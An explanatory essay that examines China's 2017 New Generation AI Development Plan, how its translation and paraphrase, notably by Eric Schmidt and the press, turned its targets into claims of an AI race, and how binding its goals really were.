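# How Washington read China's 2017 AI plan, and whether that reading created the "AI race"

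## Where the 2017 plan came from and who read it in Washington

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The plan set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. American executives, military leaders, reporters and commissions soon cited it as proof that China was racing to overtake the United States. Some specialists who worked from the Chinese text thought the alarm was overdone. They disagreed with the alarmed readers about China itself and about what sort of document a Chinese plan is.

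### What a Chinese development plan is

Beijing publishes many plans. Lorand Laskai wrote that most are vague and forgettable in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, an August 2017 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. They usually tell officials in ministries and provinces what the leadership's priorities are. Laskai found the AI plan unusually ambitious but otherwise typical, with a long list of technologies and few concrete steps towards any of them.

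The four people who translated the plan into English published an analysis of it on 1 August. In the first part of Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the China scholar Rogier Creemers described the reasoning behind such documents. The Communist Party identifies one fundamental problem of the age, which at that time was the gap between the nation's material needs and its productivity. Officials write plans to solve the smaller problems that follow from it. In his account, AI was meant to remedy rising healthcare costs in an ageing country, congested cities and unaccountable civil servants, and military modernisation was one goal among several.

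Creemers contrasted the plan with the American Moon landing, which had a single clear objective. The plan looked more like a "Santa's list", and its drafters had included some passages only to placate agencies whose consent they needed. But he warned against dismissing it, because officials use up political capital on a document of this rank and considerable money would follow. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military who had translated the plan with Creemers and wrote the third part, put more weight on the money and took the plan more seriously. She thought its detailed agenda and significant funding made it more than rhetoric.

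Paul Triolo, another of the translators, and Jimmy Goodrich noted in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that national drives for the "internet of things" in 2008 and "big data" in 2013 had apparently petered out. By contrast, Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, credited the AI plan with mobilising ministries, local governments and companies, mostly by steering existing state investment funds towards AI.

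### Two years of earlier plans

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an Oxford University study, Jeffrey Ding (2018) begins a list of myths with the belief that Chinese AI planning started with the State Council's 2017 plan. AI was already part of "Internet Plus", a July 2015 programme for spreading internet technology through the economy. In May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central economic planning ministry, and three other agencies issued a three-year AI plan under the Internet Plus heading. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provides an English version, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The agencies wrote that by 2018 Chinese AI would reach international parity, several Chinese firms would lead the world in key areas, and the market for AI applications would be worth about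 100 billion yuan.

That language is already close to the language that drew so much attention in 2017. In July 2017 the State Council set 2020 as the year for catching up with the most advanced countries, two years later than the deadline set fourteen months earlier.

A second line of planning came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body of senior engineers, which proposed a research programme called "AI 2.0". Its topics included learning from big data, the pooled intelligence of large crowds of people online, autonomous systems, and hybrids of human and machine intelligence. In July 2016 the government announced fifteen science "megaprojects" for the period to 2030, without AI among them, and in February 2017 it added AI as the sixteenth. Megaproject status brings substantial funding, according to Ding, so part of the research agenda had a claim on state money five months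 before the State Council issued its plan. The plan included the same technologies. According to CSET, Pan Yunhe, an academician of the academy, went on to head the 27-member committee that the science ministry set up to advise on the plan.

By the summer of 2017, the plan was publicly known. Premier Li Keqiang had mentioned AI in the government's annual work report for the first time, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund for the industry. On 29 June, the science minister, Wan Gang, told an audience in Tianjin that a national AI strategy was coming soon, as Ma and Zhang (2017) reported in *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*.

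Wan's Ministry of Science and Technology led the drafting. It had run the state's main research programmes for decades and controlled most central research funding, but Triolo and Graham Webster, in the second part of the translators' analysis, described it as a waning force. Laskai read the plan partly as the ministry's attempt to win back authority over high technology from the academies and rival ministries. New America noted that the planning commission still had wide discretion over subsidies. Some of the plan's grandeur was probably meant for a domestic audience, because by tying AI to nearly every other science programme, the ministry was also arguing for its own importance.

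### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

The most familiar account of the plan's origin starts with AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, then the best player in the world, in May 2017. When the State Council released its plan that July, The New York Times reported that two professors who advised the Chinese government had called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment". The phrase refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which shocked the United States into spending much more on science and space.

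The evidence for this story is thin, given how much people have relied on it. The Times did not name the professors, as Quartz pointed out at the time, and the later versions rely on the same interview. They also describe the two professors differently. Quartz says they had advised China on AI in general, while Ding says they had consulted on the plan itself. The chronology suggests that AlphaGo more likely moved AI up China's list of priorities than put it there. AI was in the Internet Plus programme eight months before Lee lost. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI* (2020), an article about a paper by Chinese scientists, many of whom had worked on the plan, gives the plan's span as 2015 to 2030, which also starts before the match.

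The phrase's spread in America is better documented. In the professors' comparison, an American company had launched the satellite and China had received the shock. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) repeated the remark three days after the plan's release, under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S." By 3 August, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence policy, had carried a press article containing the remark on its website (CNAS, 2017). That article still described China as the country receiving the wake-up call.

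American commentators then began using the Sputnik comparison, which had described Chinese alarm at American progress, to argue that the United States should be alarmed at Chinese progress. In November Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, said in an interview that Washington should respond to China's strategy at the highest levels, as it had to Sputnik. The technology site Slashdot summarised the interview in *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017). An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations described the 2016 match as China's Sputnik moment and called for an American surge of comparable size, without which Chinese dominance of AI was "likely".

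### The American readers

Most people in Washington could read the plan only because Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Kania had translated it into English, in what is now DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Think tanks were the first to discuss it. CNAS and the Council on Foreign Relations both published on Chinese AI strategy for readers in the defence and foreign policy agencies.

Technology executives brought the plan to a wider audience. The most important was Eric Schmidt, Google's longtime chief executive. MacroPolo's *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) reports that Schmidt cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, and that senior military leaders and AI entrepreneurs spoke of a new "space race" that America was losing. Schmidt also became chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created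 in 2018 to advise it and the president.

Congress and the Pentagon were worried about Chinese technology before anyone translated the plan. Kania mentioned in August 2017 that Chinese investors had been buying into Silicon Valley AI start-ups, and that when the plan came out, Washington was already debating whether to give the committee that screens foreign investment more power to stop them.

### Competition, race and arms race

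Race framing describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one will win and the other will lose. Countries compete in many other industries without anyone calling it a race. In the car industry, for example, several companies can prosper at once, and no country ever wins outright.

Chinese officials did speak of competition. Presenting the plan two days after its release, one vice minister of science said that many countries used AI to strengthen their competitiveness and national security. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), another vice minister, Li Meng, denied any aim of challenging other countries' status, but a reassurance given through the state news agency is weak evidence of intent. Ding, who had no such reason to reassure anyone, thought it a reasonable hypothesis that Beijing saw AI partly as a two-sided competition, since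 Chinese planners used American strategy as their main point of reference.

A race also needs a finish line, and Triolo and Webster doubted that AI had one. A Chinese company might become unmatched at processing Chinese and still be unable to sell the same service in other languages, so leading "in AI" could mean different things in different markets.

An arms race is a still narrower idea, in which each state builds up its military AI in response to the other. The plan gave this reading some support because it included military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. But showing that there is an arms race requires evidence of military programmes on both sides and some sign that each is a reaction to the other, which a target for industrial output cannot provide. An influential Chinese government think tank also urged the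 country's leaders to avoid an AI arms race, in a September 2018 white paper highlighted by CNAS (2019).

Writers on all sides have used these terms interchangeably. Ding listed "China is winning the AI arms race" as a myth and answered it with an index of national AI potential, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. The index covers chips, data, research and commercial activity. It is a useful first estimate of who was ahead in 2018, but it has no military component.

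### Aspiration, target, commitment, forecast

Suppose a family says it would like a new kitchen one day. That is an aspiration, a wish that binds nobody to act. If the family says it wants the kitchen by next Christmas, the wish has a date and has become a target. It becomes a commitment if the family signs a contract with a builder, sets aside money for the work, and agrees that the builder will lose part of the fee for every week of delay. A neighbour who predicts that the job will drag on until Easter is making a forecast, which may turn out right or wrong whatever the family wants.

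A commitment can be distinguished from a target by who is bound, what resources they have, and what happens if they fail. The 2016 Internet Plus plan is weak on all three. It instructed departments and regions to clarify their division of responsibilities, which means the division was not yet clear. It listed funding sources, including the central budget and venture capital, but gave no sums. It included a promise to track progress but no penalty for missing the 2018 goals.

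*China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, a 2017 MIT Technology Review article, reported that the Chinese government had pledged to invest about $15 billion in the AI industry by 2018. At the exchange rate of the time, that was roughly 100 billion yuan, the figure the 2016 plan gave for the size of the AI market in 2018. If the number came from there, a target for customer spending was misreported as a pledge of government money.

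The larger plan of 2017 raises two questions. The first is whether its American reception created the race framing, or whether people in Washington already talked that way and used the plan as convenient evidence. The second is whether they treated an aspiration as a commitment. The answer to one doesn't settle the other, since readers could have misjudged how firmly the plan bound anyone while adding nothing new to the talk of a race. They could also have read it correctly, as a wish, and still started that talk, because a rival's open wish to lead the world may be alarming even without a budget.

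## What the plan says about 2030

The plan has six parts. The first describes the state of the field, the second sets out principles and goals, and the third, by far the longest, lists tasks. The other three cover money, supporting rules and organisation. The passage on 2030 is the last of three steps in the second part and fills less than a page.

### Three steps and their numbers

Under the plan, Chinese AI technology and applications would be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, in DigiChina's translation. By 2025, China would achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some technologies and applications would reach a world-leading level. By 2030, China's theories, technologies and applications would reach that level, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center".

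The State Council set two yearly output targets for each step. One is for the core AI industry, meaning firms whose main product is AI. The other is for related industries, whose growth the core firms would drive. Both targets are for company output, not government spending.

| Step | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) |
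| 2025 | World-leading in some areas | Over 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($739 billion) |
| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.48 trillion) |

The dollar figures use the exchange rate in the government's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017). For the core industry, the targets imply growth of about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year after that. But the plan gives no figure for 2017 and doesn't list the firms that belonged to the core, so an official who wanted to report success in 2020 would have had some freedom in choosing what to count.

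The plan took its 2030 date from a broader innovation strategy that the Communist Party and the State Council had issued in May 2016. That strategy aimed to make China an "innovative nation" by 2020, an international leader in innovation by 2030 and a world powerhouse in science and technology by 2050, according to Xinhua's *Guideline for China's innovation-driven development published* (2016). At a press briefing on 21 July 2017, a reporter asked how the AI plan's dates fitted with the strategy's. A science ministry official replied that they matched closely, according to the transcript from China's State Council Information Office (2017). The 2030 date is therefore weak evidence of when the plan's drafters expected AI to mature.

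Translation also affects how firm the goals sound. Chinese verbs have no tense, and the drafters mostly wrote the three steps as a year followed by a bare verb. DigiChina's translation uses "will have achieved" for 2020 and "should achieve" for 2030. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), uses "we shall make". Elsa Kania, one of DigiChina's translators, wrote in *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), reprinted in the Chinese magazine 中国经贸聚焦, that China "intends to have become" the premier centre. The same kind of Chinese sentence has been put into English as a forecast, a vow and a statement of purpose. Kania's "intends" is the safest, because the passage's heading is "strategic objectives".

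### "The main centre" or "a major centre"

The Chinese State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) sets the goal for 2030 as 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, which is word for word "become world *zhuyao* artificial intelligence innovation centre". The adjective 主要 (*zhuyao*) can mean either "main" or "major". Chinese has no articles and usually doesn't mark plurals, so the grammar doesn't distinguish "the main centre" from "a major centre". The difference matters because the world can have several major centres at once, but if China becomes the main centre, the United States has lost that position.

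DigiChina translated the phrase as "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs used "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world", which is awkward because "the" suggests one centre and "major" suggests several. Kania's "premier" is the strongest of the three because it means first in rank.

The plan uses 主要 in both senses elsewhere. Its first part refers to 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several. Its goals for 2025 say that AI will become the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading, where the natural translation is "main driving force". The first example is closer to the 2030 goal, because both put "world" directly before 主要.

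The 2030 goal is unclear about whether China would be one centre among several or the top one. The drafters could have specified the first meaning by adding 之一 ("one of") or the second by adding 第一 ("first"). They did use 第一 in another passage, where they called data and knowledge the first factor in economic growth. They may have been content with the vagueness in the 2030 goal.

Xi Jinping applied the same pattern to science as a whole in a May 2018 speech, and translators again disagreed over how to render 主要. DigiChina's version is titled *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*. *Xi speech reminds cadres that China is staying the course*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, has "the world's main scientific center". But Xinhua's *Xi calls for building China into world science and technology leader* (2018) has "a major world center", and the official English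 edition of the speech, *Make China a Global Center for Science and Innovation* (2021), leaves the word out of its title.

State media writing for foreigners have a motive to sound modest, and their wording has been inconsistent, so it doesn't prove that foreigners exaggerated the plan's goal. The government's English summary of the AI plan uses "a global innovation center", and *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (Zhang, 2017), an article in the state-run China Daily, uses "an innovation center". But *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), written for China's state broadcaster, uses "the world's premier". The agreement among American translations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Creemers, Kania, Triolo and Webster worked on both the AI plan and Xi's speech.

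"Primary" became the usual wording among American specialists. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished the DigiChina translation in *In Their Own Words*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* still uses "world's primary AI innovation center".

### A leading level or the sole leader

The other half of the goal is that Chinese AI should reach 世界领先水平, a "world-leading level". The plan uses the term loosely enough to cover several leaders at once, whereas in English a country that leads the world is normally ahead of everyone else. It calls for several "globally leading" companies by 2020 and a batch of "globally leading" research and training bases by 2030. It also describes Chinese speech and image recognition as already world-leading in 2017. Vice Minister Li Meng made the same claim at the briefing, and in the same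 answer he placed China among the first tier of countries.

"Leading" is still a step up from the 2020 goal of keeping pace with the world's *advanced* level. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs blurred this difference when it translated the 2030 goal for industrial competitiveness as "international advanced level", although the Chinese word means "leading".

Some English accounts also dropped words about the scope of the goals. The 2025 goal covers "some" technologies, and the 2030 goal includes the word 总体, "overall". DigiChina left out "overall", while China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) translated it as "generally". The word makes the goal broader than a lead in one or two specialities, but it also leaves room for China to trail in some. Kania's summary of the 2025 step dropped "some technologies", so that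 China would "reach a leading level" that year. A news report beneath her article in the magazine gave 2025 as the date for China to become a world leader, five years earlier than the plan does.

On balance, the Chinese text supports a goal of being in the leading group across most of the field by 2030. It is compatible with a wish to be first, though the drafters never wrote that. The trade-policy database Global Trade Alert, in *China State Council released plan to nurture artificial intelligence AI industry* (2017), described the goal as being the "unquestioned world leader", a phrase with no equivalent in the Chinese. Eric Schmidt used the word "dominate" when he paraphrased the plan in the autumn of 2017, but it appears in none of the plan's goals for China. The closest term is 主导权, a controlling or dominant position, which the drafters said the major developed countries were trying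 to obtain. DigiChina translated it more mildly, as "the initiative".

### Competition and defence

Readers who saw a race in the plan had good evidence in its text. The opening paragraph lists building a Chinese "first-mover advantage" among the plan's aims. The first part calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says the major developed countries are treating it as a strategy for economic strength and national security. China must therefore "firmly seize the strategic initiative". At the briefing, Li said that Xi himself had called for China to get in ahead of others in AI.

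By 2030 China would also be "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". The phrase comes from war, where whoever holds the high ground controls the land below. It is the best evidence in the plan for the sole-leader reading, because opposing sides rarely hold the same high ground. But it is also a stock phrase of Chinese industrial policy, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The plan is explicit about the military. Its main thread is the "deep integration" of AI with the economy, society and national defence, and one of its six groups of tasks is military-civil fusion. Under that heading, universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry would set up regular channels of communication. Capable civilian researchers would join major defence projects, and AI would support command decisions, war games and equipment. (DigiChina's version translates the Chinese term for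 war-gaming as "military deduction".) Beijing was open about this, since the English summary also listed military command, equipment and drills among the uses of AI.

However, this group of tasks takes up only one paragraph, with no weapons, budgets or deadlines in it. The paragraph shows that the leadership wanted the armed forces to benefit from AI, but it is not evidence of an arms race, because the plan describes no foreign military programme for China to respond to.

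The plan never names the United States (美国) and refers only to "developed countries". Wang's report for the state broadcaster introduced the comparison, saying that Chinese companies would reach the level of "leading countries like the US" by 2020. At the briefing, a Phoenix Television reporter asked what the plan meant for challenging America's exclusive lead. Li replied that China didn't mean to challenge anyone, then listed the areas in which it was behind.

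The plan's omission of the United States by name proves little, because any official reading about "major developed countries" would have thought of the United States first, and a government can leave out a rival's name for diplomatic reasons. The choice of words is slightly more informative. The plan repeatedly uses 竞争 (competition), but it uses 竞赛, the word in the Chinese term for "arms race", only once, to refer to AI contests for getting the public interested in science.

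### Hospitals, courts and orchards

Most of the plan is about China's domestic problems, such as slowing growth, an ageing population and strained resources. It calls for surgical robots and diagnostic assistants in hospitals, companions for lonely old people, and smart orchards and fisheries. Courts would use AI to collect evidence and analyse cases, and schools would gradually introduce programming lessons.

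Some of these public services amount to surveillance. The plan says AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. It also calls for police products that combine video analysis with biometric identification. A reader could find this alarming without seeing it as evidence of a race, because the people being watched are Chinese citizens.

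The plan openly acknowledged China's weaknesses. It said the country lacked "major original results" and was well behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The supply of top researchers was "far from meeting demand". These admissions make it hard to argue that Beijing thought it was about to win. It may still have had a race in mind, since a government that believes it is behind may try harder to catch up.

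The plan's passages on openness are also compatible with competition between countries. Open source is one of the plan's four basic principles, alongside technological leadership, systematic planning and a dominant role for the market. The drafters welcomed foreign research centres in China, encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign firms and work with leading universities abroad, and wanted to recruit the world's best scientists.

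The plan's passages on regulation fit a race less well, if a race means putting speed before everything else. The plan set goals for regulation at every step up to 2030, though it left the details for later. By 2025 China would have a first set of AI laws and ethical norms and be able to assess and control the safety of AI. Regulators would hold designers accountable and monitor how people used the products. The plan listed employment as the main concern in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and it called for work with other countries on safety and common rules.

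The plan uses the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, only once, in a list of research topics. The term is hard to recognize in DigiChina's translation, which reads "common AI data models." Li told reporters that experts around the world did not expect AI to come close to human intelligence until around 2050.

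### Who was bound, and by what

A commitment needs someone responsible for it, resources for the work and a consequence for failure. The plan is strongest on responsibility. The State Council addressed it to every provincial government and every ministry and told them to implement it conscientiously. A high-level party and government group on science reform would coordinate the work, and a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology would handle implementation. The ministry also shared responsibility for the AI megaproject with other departments.

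These arrangements cover the plan as a whole. No ministry or province is responsible for the 1 trillion yuan of core output, and nobody is responsible for China's position in the world. The drafters wrote in the last part that officials should still break down the tasks, name the responsible bodies and draw up schedules. The State Council had been more precise in its industrial plan of November 2016, which has an appendix listing the ministries responsible for each technology, according to CSET's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016).

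The plan is much less specific about money. It calls for more government funding, but its section on resources contains no sum. That section begins with an instruction to make full use of existing funds and facilities. Existing state investment funds would also support suitable projects, and the government would try to attract venture capital and other private money. When a reporter asked about investment in the megaproject, the officials gave no figure. They described its research topics and said that central government, local governments, companies and private investors would all contribute.

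Some English accounts made the plan's financial promises larger than they were in Chinese. The drafters had *encouraged* leading companies and industry alliances to set up a commercial AI development fund. The government's English summary left out the companies and said that "a development fund for AI should be set up". Kania then wrote that the Chinese government would "establish a national development fund for AI". DigiChina's translators misread the Chinese word for "fund" as "base", so the fund does not appear in their version. Global Trade Alert wrote that targeted firms would get "full use" of government funds, but the closest Chinese phrase is the instruction about existing money.

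The plan sets no penalty for missing a target. Officials would assess progress every year and at mid-term, then adjust the plan to reflect results and new technology. That is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but it also means they could revise a goal they were about to miss. One passage does call for tougher punishment, but for people who misuse data, invade privacy or violate ethics.

By this test the 2030 goal is a target, because it has a date and its industrial part has numbers. The instructions to create an office and run a megaproject are closer to commitments, because a named ministry had to carry them out. The goal of becoming a main or major innovation centre is the least binding, since the drafters gave no way of measuring it. *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the State Council's AI Plus programme for spreading AI through the economy and government, sets a 2030 target that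 is easier to measure, an adoption rate above 90% for new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications.

The wording is still good evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted. According to Li, the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership, approved the plan before its release. The plan was also an instruction to Chinese officials, so it is more reliable on this point than a speech to foreign visitors would be. But the wording does not show how much money was behind the plan, or what would happen to provincial officials who did nothing.

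## Speeches and press coverage, 2017 and 2018

The first English articles on the plan appeared within hours of its release on 20 July 2017. DigiChina didn't publish its full translation until twelve days later, so reporters could work only from the Chinese text, official summaries and one another's stories. Within two days they had made most of the mistakes that appear in later speeches and reports.

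### The first days

On 21 July, the Reuters story *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges U.S. dominance* (Cadell and Jourdan, 2017) said that China planned to become a world leader in AI by 2025. That date is five years too early, because the State Council's goal for 2025 covered only "some" technologies. Reuters is a wire service, so newspapers in places as far apart as Illinois and Pakistan printed the same sentence. The story also presented the plan as a challenge to American dominance, which the State Council had not done explicitly.

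The language of domination appeared just as early, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. Its article *World dominance in three steps* gave all three dates correctly, though the opening sentence said China planned to "leap frog ahead of the United States". The trade publication Data Center Dynamics also described the goal for 2030 as "dominance" in its report on the release, *China announces major AI plans, hopes to become world leader by 2030*.

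On 31 July a writer for TOP500 (2017), a site that ranks supercomputers, interpreted the plan's 2030 goal as including something close to human-level intelligence. The plan's one mention of AGI doesn't support that reading.

Some early writers were unimpressed. Pachal (2017), in *China thinks it can build better AI than Google by spending tons of money*, called the timetable a tacit admission that China was behind. He expected the effort to keep China among the AI powers without making it the leader. RADII's *AI Builds Up in China, Divides US Tech Titans*, from a site about Chinese culture and technology, warned that China had an underdog's habit of announcing its goals loudly. But it also repeated a claim that official forecasts put AI-related industry at 26% of Chinese GDP by 2030. That number appears to come from the consulting firm PwC, which estimated AI's contribution to the Chinese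 economy at 26.1% of GDP in the same year. If so, PwC's forecast was misattributed to the Chinese government within a week.

### What specialists wrote in August

From 1 August anyone in Washington could read the whole plan in English. DigiChina's translators introduced it as an "important aspirational document". In their accompanying analysis, Creemers wrote that it would be an error to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". Triolo and Webster expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, but they credited private firms' momentum and doubted that a government plan would be decisive.

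Laskai put China's existing AI industry at about 10 billion yuan, so the 2030 target of 1 trillion meant a hundredfold increase, which he called a tall order. The 2020 target of 150 billion yuan would require fifteenfold growth in three years, whereas the later targets imply only about 20% a year, so Laskai and the State Council were probably counting different sets of firms. He predicted that the more spectacular parts of the plan would be abandoned, but thought it might still succeed because China was putting resources into AI across the whole of society.

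These specialists had read the plan closely, thought much of it vague, and were careful about how far it bound anyone, but they still wrote about a race. Laskai called the plan China's "opening salvo in the global race to dominate AI". Kania wrote in the DigiChina analysis that China might surpass the United States and lead the world in AI.

### Schmidt's three sentences

On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt spoke at a CNAS conference on AI and security. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. His interviewer, Paul Scharre of CNAS, asked how the United States compared with China in AI talent and innovation. According to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt replied that China had announced its strategy a month earlier and that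 he had read it. China had in fact announced it more than three months earlier. Schmidt called the strategy "pretty simple" and summed it up in three steps.

| Year | Goal in the plan | Schmidt's version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | "they will have caught up" | Target becomes forecast |
| 2025 | World-leading level in some technologies and applications | "they will be better than us" | "Some" disappears, and the United States becomes the yardstick |
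| 2030 | World-leading level overall, and a main or major centre of innovation | "they will dominate the industries of AI" | A leading level becomes domination |

He then told the audience that the Chinese government had said this itself.

The first line is a fair summary, except that it turns a target into a forecast. Even that change may have come from DigiChina's translation, which uses the phrase "will have achieved". Someone who had read it and was speaking from memory could easily say "will have caught up".

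The second line is further from the plan, because a country can reach the world-leading level in a few fields while remaining behind in others, and "better than us" isn't limited to particular fields. The third line also differs from the plan, since several countries can be at a leading level together but they can't all dominate. Schmidt had some excuse, since the plan also refers to "occupying the commanding heights" of AI technology and sets large output targets for the industry. One could reasonably have inferred from this that Beijing would like to dominate, but Schmidt presented that inference about Chinese motives as the government's own statement.

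Schmidt attributed the three steps to Beijing, and that matters more than any single word he used. The audience could have weighed his own prediction as one executive's opinion, but steps attributed to Beijing sounded like a timetable.

Schmidt's own prediction was much milder. A few minutes later, an audience member asked him how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue but that China would catch up very quickly, so that the two would "possibly" be at about the same level by the end of that period. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. Five years from the speech was late 2022, two years after China would already have caught up according to his summary, so he evidently didn't believe at least the first step of the timetable himself.

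Geoff Odlum of the State Department asked Schmidt whether technology companies would accept limits that might prevent an AI arms race. He overstated Schmidt's earlier summary, saying Schmidt had predicted that China would be *ahead* by 2020. Schmidt did not challenge the date. He did object to the premise of a race, answering that Chinese progress concerned him but "doesn't necessarily mean that its an arms race".

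Schmidt wanted Washington to adopt a national AI strategy, spend more on basic research and admit more foreign scientists, including Iranians. He compared the moment with Sputnik and said he didn't care whether fear or leadership got the country to act. The three steps in China's plan were useful for that argument because they were short, had dates and seemed to be China's own words.

### How the paraphrase travelled

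The Pentagon's own news story, Garamone (2017), *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says*, had a fairly mild headline. Other outlets put the 2025 step in their headlines. Military.com's *Google Exec: China to Outpace US in Artificial Intelligence by 2025* (2017) opened with Schmidt predicting that China would surpass the United States in seven years unless America changed its mindset. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* also attributed the forecast to him. Schmidt had presented a Chinese goal as a Chinese forecast, and both headlines presented it as his own forecast.

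The Defense One article was more careful than its headline. It included his assumption that the American lead would last another five years and his dislike of the term "arms race". It also quoted him as saying "and *then* that China will catch up", but the CNAS transcript has no "then". With that word, China catches up after the five years rather than during them. CNAS edited its transcript for clarity, so it's hard to know which wording he used.

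The largest change was in the Washington Examiner's *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence*. "Plans" in the headline could be a noun or a verb, but in the article's first sentence China's military is doing the planning. The plan came from the State Council, a civilian cabinet, and Schmidt had said that China would use AI for "commercial as well as military objectives". "Dominate" was Schmidt's word, but a reader who saw only the headline would have taken it for China's. Citing DoD News, the Pentagon's news service, the article also listed overtaking American capabilities as early as 2020 among Beijing's stated goals, the same mistake Odlum had made at the event.

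A month later CNAS carried the opening of *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations' blog. Dated 4 December, it began with Schmidt's "wake-up call" and said China had announced that it "would lead the world in AI technology by 2025". The date was wrong, and the writer may have got it from Schmidt's second step or from the Reuters story in July, which contained the same error. The commentary's case for taking China seriously didn't depend on the date. It pointed out that Chinese programmers now routinely won international machine-learning competitions, and that the search company Baidu had built a speech recognition system that outperformed humans a year before any Western firm did. It also acknowledged that China was not yet the overall leader.

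Writers who weren't sounding an alarm also paraphrased the goal strongly. In a February 2018 article for MacroPolo, Matt Sheehan quoted it in DigiChina's translation, then a few paragraphs later restated it as becoming "the clear world leader in AI by 2030", though nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "clear". Yet Sheehan was one of the more careful writers on how the plan worked. He contrasted it with China's high-speed railways, which central officials had designed and state companies had built for about $360 billion. The AI plan, he wrote, was closer to a "wish list" from which ambitious local officials could choose. He counted 530 words of strategic objectives in the English translation and 6,704 words of tasks. Most commentators, he observed, had concentrated on the objectives, which were also the source of almost every headline about the plan.

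By autumn 2018, reporters were using similar language without attributing it to anyone. BigDATAwire's *Filling Policy Void, U.S. AI Report Outlines Stakes* (2018) described a strategy of catching up by 2020 and "becoming dominant by 2030", and added that few would dispute Beijing's "commitment" to AI. Axios' *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China* (2018) described the plan as already "propelling" Chinese research, and the two countries as in a race for the technology's economic and military rewards.

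A dated quotation is good evidence of when somebody used a word, but not of where they found it. The December commentary names Schmidt, which is good evidence that part of its material came from him. The BigDATAwire reporter doesn't name Schmidt in describing the strategy, and could have drawn on his speech, found "dominance" in the Hong Kong press of July 2017, or shortened the plan in the same way independently.

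Quotations are even weaker evidence of influence on policy. They don't show whether an official who heard the speech changed a budget or a vote because of it, or what that official would have believed if China had never published a plan. People also remember the striking examples. *China's AI dreams* (2018), an article on CNAS's website, described China's aim as becoming "a world leader" and its aspirations as economic as much as political. Such descriptions are accurate, but people rarely repeat them. To find out how common the alarmed reading was, someone would have to count all the coverage, including the dull articles.

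### The $150 billion

The plan set a 2030 output target for the core AI industry of 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, a year. Most reporters who cited the target described it correctly. SiliconANGLE's *China launches grand plan to become world leader in AI by 2030* (2017) gave it as "an AI industry worth $148 billion a year". The New York Times also described the target correctly in Metz (2018), *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, an otherwise alarmed story about the plan. Laskai and Sheehan described it correctly too, although Sheehan's figure was $160 billion because the yuan had risen.

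The clearest case of the press reporting the plan's output targets as government spending appeared on the day the plan was released. The Next Web's *China says it'll be world AI leader by 2025* (2017) reported that Beijing would raise government spending on core AI programmes to $22 billion in the next few years and to nearly $60 billion a year by 2025. Those sums are the plan's output targets for 2020 and 2025. The article cited Reuters on another point, and Reuters gave the same two sums as the size of the industry, so The Next Web probably made the mistake when rewriting the Reuters report.

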